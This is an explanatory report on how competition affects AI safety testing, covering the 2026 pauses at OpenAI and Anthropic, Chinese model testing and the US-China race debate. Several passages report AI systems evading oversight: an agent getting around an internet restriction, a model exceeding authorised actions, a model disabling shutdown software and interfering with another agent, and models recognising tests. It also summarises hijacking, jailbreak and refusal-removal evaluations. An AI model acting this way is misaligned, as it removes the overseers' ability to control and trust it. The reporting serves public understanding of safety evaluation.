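Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this original wording. Under the more specific May 2025 version, if a model still in training became as capable as one that needed stronger protection against theft, Anthropic would pause the training until that protection was in place.

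Even then, Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and urge the US government to regulate. News reports that describe the old promise as unconditional leave out this exception.

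Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful ones would set the pace. It says this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to meeting the industry-wide standard alone.

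Competition was not the only reason Anthropic changed its safety policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic also thought the old policy gave it an incentive to deny that a model was dangerous. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. An honest assessment matters more than a strict rule that encourages a dishonest one, but Anthropic could also have kept the rule and let outsiders judge when a model had crossed the threshold.

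An Anthropic employee who pushed for the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its policy, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that Anthropic employees had called the policy binding more than a dozen times.

Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July 2026. Version 3.4 (2026) contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, defined as those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that are associated with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

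| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay until its own risk reduction matches or exceeds theirs |
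| A competitor adopts a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic does not promise to delay if a close competitor has a highly capable model and weak safety measures. Formal models of a race predict the most pressure to cut corners in this situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the table does not cover, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement when waiting would most hurt its competitive position.

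The table also does not cover less capable models. A model could help someone make a biological weapon long before it could replace Anthropic's researchers. The company promises to maintain particular protections against that danger, including filters that block dangerous requests, but it does not promise to hold a model back until those protections meet the standard it recommends for the industry.

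The changes at both companies are strong evidence that competition affects what executives will promise. They are weaker evidence that it affects testing, because a company can test a model thoroughly and still release it despite worrying results. They do suggest that such results are less likely to stop a release if a careless rival is close behind.

### The pauses of 2026

At least one company stopped work in the summer and autumn of 2026 despite competition. On 7 August OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this was possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

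On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites a recent security incident involving its AI agents and early evidence that Astra might be its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development in that case. OpenAI therefore kept an expensive promise it had made more than a year earlier.

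OpenAI's August pause covered only high-risk training and testing of models that could run code or reach outside systems, while product work and most research continued, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The company later wrote in *Path to Astra* that the run had restarted on 28 August. Astra's release began on 3 September, according to AFP, less than four weeks after OpenAI first slowed the model's development.

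The new safeguards may slow companies down more than the pause did. Constantin estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent more computing power. If that applied to an entire training run, a run that used to take ten weeks would take twelve on the same chips. A company in a close race would face that delay with every model, whereas a two-week pause happens once.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. In September, one of its agents got around a restriction on internet access during training. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. It planned to resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, but it is unclear whether it has resumed.

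At about the same time, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters. OpenAI's decision to give up a planned release after a test found a problem is the best evidence that its testing is more than a formality.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, cites the training pause and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as examples of the company's caution. However, OpenAI continued to release products. Its *Safety* page lists a 5 November announcement of GPT-6 Cyber, an agent for security work.

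In August, after incidents with its own models, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. That period has long passed, but no announcement cited here confirms that all the work has resumed.

Both companies suspended some evaluations as well as training, because testing a model that can attack real computers is itself dangerous. They tested less in those weeks out of caution, but anyone who counted only the days or the number of tests would have concluded that they were becoming more careless.

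The pauses are credible evidence of caution because they put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race", eWeek reports. Fortune (2026) described a different kind of competition, in which OpenAI and Anthropic each tried to appear more concerned about safety without slowing so much that customers left. Some people in the industry also credited the pauses to an open letter from AI company employees.

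But every pause followed an incident, a warning sign or a bad test result. The pauses show that both companies will give up time once they have found a problem, but not that either spends enough time looking for problems in advance. By the time the companies paused, serious incidents had already happened. A slower pace might have prevented some of them, but the evidence cited here does not show whether it would have.

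### Did Chinese rivals add to the pressure?

Chinese competition is a poor explanation for the single week of tests on GPT-4o. The tests took place in May 2024, eight months before DeepSeek's R1 convinced many Americans that Chinese developers were serious rivals in frontier AI.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Altman praised it on X, called the new competition invigorating and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" in response, meaning it would release some models sooner. Meta reportedly assigned engineers to find out how DeepSeek had kept its costs down, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that R1 made export controls more important.

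OpenAI released its next model, o3-mini, on 31 January, about when it had planned to before R1 came out. On 17 January, three days before R1's release, Altman thanked the outside safety researchers who had tested o3-mini. He wrote that OpenAI had settled on a final version and planned to release it in about two weeks. R1 cannot have shortened tests that were already over, though it may have affected later models.

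Accounts of the April 2025 report on OpenAI's testing name different rivals. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) mentions open-weight models from companies such as DeepSeek, while City AM lists only American companies. Both are second-hand summaries, and TechBriefly may have added DeepSeek as background. The timing doesn't show which rivals put pressure on OpenAI either, because DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok 3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all came out in the three months before the report.

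OpenAI has reacted just as clearly to American rivals. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google's Gemini 3 did well, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later. OpenAI said it had been working on the model for months. As with R1, the reaction is evidence that OpenAI hurried, but not that it shortened its safety tests.

A delay also hurts an American developer's position more against other American companies than against Chinese ones. Epoch AI's figures from May 2026, converted from points into months, put OpenAI about one month ahead of Google and four months ahead of the best open-weight models. A two-week pause would use up half of the first lead but only an eighth of the second. The conversion is crude and the gaps had probably changed by August, but the difference is large. A company that worried mainly about China could spend several extra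 weeks on testing without losing its lead.

Executives might still care more about losing to China than to one another. In the model of a race between unequal teams, a distant but more hostile rival can exert more pressure than a close one. If executives do care more about China, their reasons should appear in internal messages or records of release decisions, but the evidence cited here includes neither.

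Chinese developers could have more effect on American safety testing in future because of policies that American companies have already written. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' precautions only if every competitor with a highly capable model has strong precautions, so one Chinese developer with such a model and weak precautions would be enough to release Anthropic from the promise. OpenAI's competitor clause fits open-weight models especially well, because users can remove the safeguards from these models, and the strongest ones are Chinese. Neither company has announced that a Chinese model has triggered its policy. Whether one could depends partly on how carefully Chinese developers test and protect their models.

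## How do Chinese developers test their models?

Chinese law requires developers to test a chatbot before they offer it to the public, but mainly for prohibited content and careless handling of data. Developers do not have to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape its operator's control. Some test for these dangers anyway but rarely publish the results. Independent testers have generally found Chinese models easier to misuse than the leading American ones, although some newer Chinese models have improved.

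### What the law requires before release

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company behind it must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. That covers almost any public chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, oversees the process.

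In February 2024, TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, set out what the assessment should contain. Its document lists 31 risks, including threats to state power and socialist values, discrimination, and breaches of privacy. The developer needs at least 2,000 test questions covering them. When people check the answers to a random sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should answer. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

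A pass mark of 90 per cent allows 100 bad answers in 1,000. That may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but a single useful answer about making a pathogen could cause a disaster. Testing for that danger means finding out what the model knows and how much it would help a determined person.

The 2023 measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can use a powerful model internally without filing anything. This is a serious omission, because the worst incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 happened during testing and training, not in released products.

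### Changes since 2025

Chinese officials now write about the gravest dangers of AI, but mostly in nonbinding documents. In September 2025, TC260 and another body under the CAC released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described as a possible preview of technical standards and regulations. Lawmakers also added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but it creates no new duties for developers, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore.

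Version 3.0 of the framework followed on 14 September 2026. It warns that models could obtain permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators and conceal their abilities. But the research firm SemiAnalysis found that this version imposes no duties tied to what a model can do, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

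Rules for AI agents are changing faster. In May 2026 three central agencies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Depending on its final text, that standard could give developers their first binding duty to test for something close to loss of control. Other official work still concentrates on familiar problems. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described a state-led benchmark that covers concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

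### What companies promise and publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments to set up safety teams and have people attack their models before release. Z.ai had already joined OpenAI, Google and others at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 in agreeing to publish a framework for managing severe risks by early 2025. Z.ai had not published one by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

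Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* calls it China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose AI. An accompanying report gives results from tests of more than 20 models in seven areas of risk, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception. This shows that Chinese researchers know how to run these tests. However, the companies with the leading models did not write the framework, and neither Shanghai AI Laboratory nor Concordia AI can stop DeepSeek or Alibaba from releasing a model.

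DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of R1 in September 2025, with its paper on the model in the journal *Nature*. It rated the model's safety as moderate without outside screening, about the same as an early version of GPT-4o, and higher when a separate system screened the conversations. People who download the weights get that protection only if they set up their own screening. The evaluation came out eight months after R1's release, so it was not available to people deciding whether to use the first version at launch.

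DeepSeek says it assesses safety and runs red-team tests throughout development, and Alibaba and Tencent describe their own safety principles, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. Outsiders cannot judge such statements without test results. SemiAnalysis searched the documents accompanying 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found safety test results for 31 models (3.6 per cent), only nine of which had results by the day of release.

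These percentages make disclosure look rarer than it is for the most important models, because SemiAnalysis counted different sizes and versions separately and did not credit a smaller version with its flagship's results. It also gave no comparable figure for American developers. More troubling, it found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological dangers and loss of control. SemiAnalysis acknowledges that a missing result does not prove a company skipped the test.

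### Grades from outside

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The "risk assessment" category covers tests for dangerous capabilities and checks by outsiders. The "current harms" category includes performance on safety benchmarks, privacy and the handling of incidents.

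| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | D− | F | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | C− |
| xAI | F | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− |
| Mistral (France) | F | F | F |

The Chinese companies do worst on testing for dangerous capabilities, but on current harms Z.ai and Alibaba score higher than Meta and xAI. The grades partly depend on openness, and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, so they may not have received credit for work that outsiders could not see. Some indicators also have little to do with testing, such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 public statement on superintelligence.

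Concordia AI runs its own monitoring platform, which covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. At its start in 2025, the platform tracked models from 15 developers in several countries, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that protection against misuse was improving but protection against loss of control had stagnated. In August, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

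### American tests of Chinese models

The most detailed public tests of Chinese models come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* lists the American models as GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4.

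CAISI tested the models for hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow such instructions. CAISI also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. When jailbroken, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*.

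A newer Chinese model did better. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI hid attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents. It chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and task, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. When software searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 seemed to resist longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

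GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. CAISI gave the model 30 requests for help with plainly malicious hacking, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI set it ten tasks that involved building working attacks, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. Z.ai had published results for coding but none for hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI could not compare its findings in those areas with the developer's.

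CAISI is part of a rival government and has an interest in the results of its evaluations. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the DeepSeek evaluation to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The agency has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its duties include evaluating "adversary" systems. Its parent body, NIST, expects it to help ensure that the US dominates international standards. CAISI keeps its hijacking and misuse tests private, so outsiders cannot repeat them exactly.

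The design of the GLM-5.2 comparison also favours the American models. The American models ran with the filters that ordinary users encounter, whereas CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai might use on its own service. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between the models, but it is a less reliable guide to how carefully each developer trained its model, because some of the difference may come from the filters.

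Still, CAISI's favourable findings about GLM-5.2 are hard to explain if it only wanted to discredit Chinese developers. Britain's AISI has also taken part in some of CAISI's work. The two evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

### Tests from China and Singapore

In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, published test results for coding models. AI Safety in China reported that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

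In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Fangcun used the public interface and received no money or special access from DeepSeek. The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including blackmail scenarios. But when warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent. In another test, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

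The drop from 39 to 2 per cent suggests that the model usually obeys a clear instruction about shutdown. This is reassuring only if whoever sets up an agent thinks to give one. Fangcun's figures cannot be compared with CAISI's because Fangcun mainly tested how the model behaves as an agent, while CAISI mainly tested whether people could misuse it. The state-run Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that DeepSeek's model approached or matched leading closed foreign models in several areas.

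Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. Fangcun often noticed this, and Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, used a version of an Anthropic test and found the same awareness in several Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent on Neo Research's measure of it, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave worse in ordinary use, so good results on tests like Fangcun's are less reliable than bad ones.

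### What publishing the weights changes

Z.ai cannot repair or withdraw copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded. Users can also remove the model's refusals, for example by finding and deleting the internal signals that produce them (abliteration). CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact, so it described its results as a lower bound on how easy the model would be to misuse.

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer needs to know what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards and retrains it for a harmful purpose. Refusal rates, which Chinese law emphasises, are little help with this.

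Chinese developers have begun to respond to this problem in three ways. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro models before release. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* describes all these steps except the length of Z.ai's delay.

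Withholding the weights is the most dependable of the three approaches because it keeps Alibaba in control of the model. Z.ai's delay gave defenders time to fix known flaws but could not protect them from flaws found later. By October, Epoch AI had shown that GLM-5.3 could turn new Firefox fixes into working attacks. Weakening a model's hacking skills could give lasting protection if the skills are hard to restore, but no independent test cited here has checked this for Hy4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

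Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who said in October that hackers had already used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. But in the summer, open models were still far behind closed ones at the hardest hacking tasks. On 41 tasks that involved attacking the Chrome browser's software engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most severe outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so about 20 times on average, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

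Open weights also help defenders and independent testers. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents because more restricted American models had proved less useful. CAISI could examine GLM-5.2 in depth because anyone can download it, whereas tests of a closed model depend on the access its developer allows.

The Chinese government may soon limit what developers can publish. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list, including AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Companies must register exports of these technologies even before the list is final, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). It is unclear when publishing a model online would count as an export. "World-leading" language models could also face restrictions on use abroad,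 which would give Chinese developers a new reason to measure dangerous capabilities before release.

### Does rivalry explain the differences?

Competition at home gives Chinese developers good reasons to hurry. But testers at Chinese companies have not given public accounts like those from OpenAI's testers, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether testing has become shorter or, if so, who caused it.

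The state's priorities explain the pattern of results better than haste does. Z.ai and Alibaba earn tolerable grades for the everyday harms that Chinese regulators care about and fail on the dangers the law does not cover, whereas a company that rushed everything would probably do badly on both. The Future of Life Institute attributes their ratings largely to China's regulatory environment. Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' hacking abilities after the government proposed its export ban, although the timing alone does not prove that the proposal was the reason.

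Fear of falling behind may have led the Chinese government to put off stricter rules on dangerous capabilities, though it has drafted some. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after DeepSeek released R1, Beijing emphasized AI more as a source of economic growth but also talked more concretely about catastrophic risks. In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke publicly of AI "loss of control" for the first time on record, though DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* casts doubt on whether he meant what foreign safety researchers mean by it.

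Weak testing also exists outside the contest between the US and China. Mistral, a French company, has the lowest score in the index, and xAI fails even though it works under the same American laws as Anthropic.

Scarce computing power is a weak reason to skip automated tests. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so a thousand runs would cost $46,000. Z.ai, the model's developer, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. Expert red-teaming and laboratory studies cost more and need specialists, so small safety teams could be a bigger obstacle than scarce computing power. Chinese developers disclose little about the size of these teams. ByteDance recently created a safety department, according to Concordia AI.

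Chinese developers publish weights and long technical papers, so a general habit of secrecy does not explain the missing safety test results either. They have had less reason to publish those results. American companies expanded their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and the European Union, according to the Future of Life Institute, while Chinese law requires no comparable publication. The difference in testing may therefore be smaller than the difference in disclosure, although CAISI's results suggest that testing does differ.

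A Chinese company that tests its model well but doesn't publish the results can still affect American safety policy. Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' precautions depends on strong evidence about all of them, so Anthropic could be free of that promise if one Chinese developer kept good results private.

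## Does a race with China justify moving faster?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, but President Donald Trump did not. On 26 September Trump said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot and intended to stay ahead, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

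His reasoning, which many American politicians share, runs roughly as follows:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain a large and lasting advantage.
2. China is trying to take the lead.
3. Safety rules slow American developers appreciably.
4. Such rules therefore cost the US more than they protect.

The conclusion also depends on how much safety rules reduce the risk of disaster. By a rough comparison based on Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a rule is worth having if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than e times the amount it raises the chance of losing the race. Here e is enmity, or how much the US would mind a Chinese win.

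Suppose a rule makes a Chinese win 2 percentage points more likely. If that would be half as bad as a disaster, the rule must reduce the risk of disaster by more than 1 point to be worthwhile. If it would be just as bad, the rule must reduce the risk by more than 2 points. The reduction must be larger still if a Chinese winner would take fewer precautions than an American one.

### The case for speed

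Supporters of moving faster have different ideas of what winning means. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative. According to Asia Times, the plan predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. That is mainly a contest for customers and influence, which a country could lead without crushing its rivals.

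In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He argues that a dictator could use it to conquer other countries and make his own rule permanent. He therefore thinks the survival of democracy depends on the US and its allies developing it first.

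House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September 2026 that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

### Would a lead last?

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example of a decisive technological lead. An American-led coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, or even a few months if AI improved fast enough.

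*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and sets out what it requires. AI must take over most AI research, so that the leader pulls away from everyone else. The leader must then use its better AI to build new weapons and defences good enough to disarm a nuclear-armed rival with little loss to itself. The leader must also keep control of its AI throughout.

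Automated research could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose the US is four months ahead when its AI takes over the research and makes progress ten times as fast. By the time China reaches the same point, the US has gained 40 months of progress at the old pace. China then speeds up too, but it remains more than three years behind by that measure. If China can copy or steal each American advance within a month, the gap is only ten months. If research never speeds up, the gap stays at four months.

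Past leads have not lasted. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. The 2026 gap of three to seven months is larger than one might expect from a 2 per cent difference, but still short. But past leads are a poor guide to what would happen after AI took over research, because no country has reached that point.

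Even some critics of the race argument take this possibility seriously. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, wrote in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that AI might at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely. The military step is more doubtful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligent AI would struggle to defeat.

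A lasting lead also requires good security. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that American laboratories were so poorly protected that China could easily steal their methods, or even a finished model. If that is still true, an American company that moves faster also helps China advance. On his account, then, a rule requiring developers to protect their models could do more for the American lead than developing those models a few weeks sooner.

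### Is China trying to take the lead?

In 2017, China's State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Abiri notes that OpenAI, in a 2025 submission to the US government, warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". That is a fair summary of the plan if overtaking means having the stronger AI industry.

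A different claim is that China is racing to build superintelligence and use it to dominate the world. Beijing's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about getting AI into factories, public services and consumer products. It sets targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent use by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The targets are ambitious, but a country can meet them with models some months behind the best.

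In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that China is pursuing a "fast follow" strategy, accepting a temporary lag in chips and models while it tries to win on applications such as robots and drones. He infers that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, since they would otherwise find a lag of one or two years intolerable. But they may tolerate the lag because they cannot buy enough chips, whatever they believe.

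Some Chinese companies do aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called it his company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Amadori and colleagues. Alexander makes an exception for DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who has long described AGI as his company's aim. These statements are good evidence of what the two companies want, but they do not show that the state has organised a national effort to build AGI first.

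Rendall and colleagues find it "far from clear" that the two countries are racing. They don't see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that China does not, at least in public, talk as if it were trying to beat the US to superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom they quote, goes further, writing that the story of a US-China race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

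Some of this evidence has weakened. In 2026 Beijing told leading developers not to accept American money without approval, restricted travel by AI staff and proposed export controls on some AI tools. Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship model private. A government that saw AI as just another industry would have less reason to take such steps, but a country might also take them in response to American restrictions, so they do not establish what China is aiming for.

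However, Chinese companies still publish many of their best models, which makes little sense if the aim is a secret and decisive lead. They also spend far less than American companies, but this is weak evidence of low ambition because they are short of chips.

American officials have proposed a race more openly than Chinese officials have. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The evidence cited here includes no comparable public proposal from the Chinese government, though a secret programme would leave no public record.

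Aschenbrenner wrote that the Chinese Communist Party had not yet "woken up" to AGI but would do so as the technology's value became obvious. He argued that China could then catch up by building data centres and power stations faster than the US and stealing American methods. Because this was a prediction, evidence that China was not racing in 2024 or 2025 cannot refute it. That evidence is relevant, however, to the claim that the US has no time to make rules because China is racing now.

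### How much do safety rules slow developers?

American safety laws require fairly little. According to Alexander, the main requirements of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill are that the biggest developers publish a safety policy and the document that describes how their models should behave. These developers must also check whether a model could hack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons, report dangerous results to the government, and not punish whistleblowers.

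Alexander estimated that a large developer could run the required tests for about $25 million. He started from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models, which he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He expected OpenAI's next major model to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add 0.1 per cent to the cost. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for rules that campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits.

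Alexander also estimated that the US had ten times as much computing power as China, which he equated with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, adding 2 per cent to the cost of training would use up three to six days of the lead. If the rules added 10 per cent, five times his estimate, they would use up about two to four weeks.

These are one writer's guesses, and the conversion assumes that computing power translates neatly into time. It also treats delay as a financial cost. If a law made a company wait a month before releasing a model, it could still use the model internally and work on the next one, so it would lose sales but little of its research lead. A law that stopped training for a month would shorten that lead by almost a month.

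Nobody cited here has measured how long a safety law has delayed an American model. The nearest evidence comes from companies' voluntary precautions, such as OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026.

A law that required the monitoring in OpenAI's new safeguards could slow American developers noticeably, whereas the laws Alexander examined probably do not. Constantin estimates that these safeguards take about 20 per cent more computing power, which would equal one to two months on Alexander's scale. That is a large part of a lead of three to seven months.

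Abiri argues that good rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty about what the law will allow. He compares AI rules with environmental standards, which he credits with helping to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. A review he cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. This is evidence that not every rule is a serious burden, but car factories and power stations are very different from AI laboratories, and carmakers did not believe that a rival could win everything by finishing a few months earlier.

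Some safety rules could help the US stay ahead. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect the weights of unreleased models, which may encourage better defences against spies. Other rules could do more harm than Alexander's 2 per cent suggests. He worries about Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which would have required schools, hospitals and businesses to assess AI systems every year for discrimination. Rules like that hardly affect frontier research, but they slow the use of AI, which is where China competes best.

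Chip exports affect the American lead far more than any of these laws do. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, for the computing power each country would add in 2026. The US would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the US government also allowed large sales of advanced chips to China, the ratio could fall to about two.

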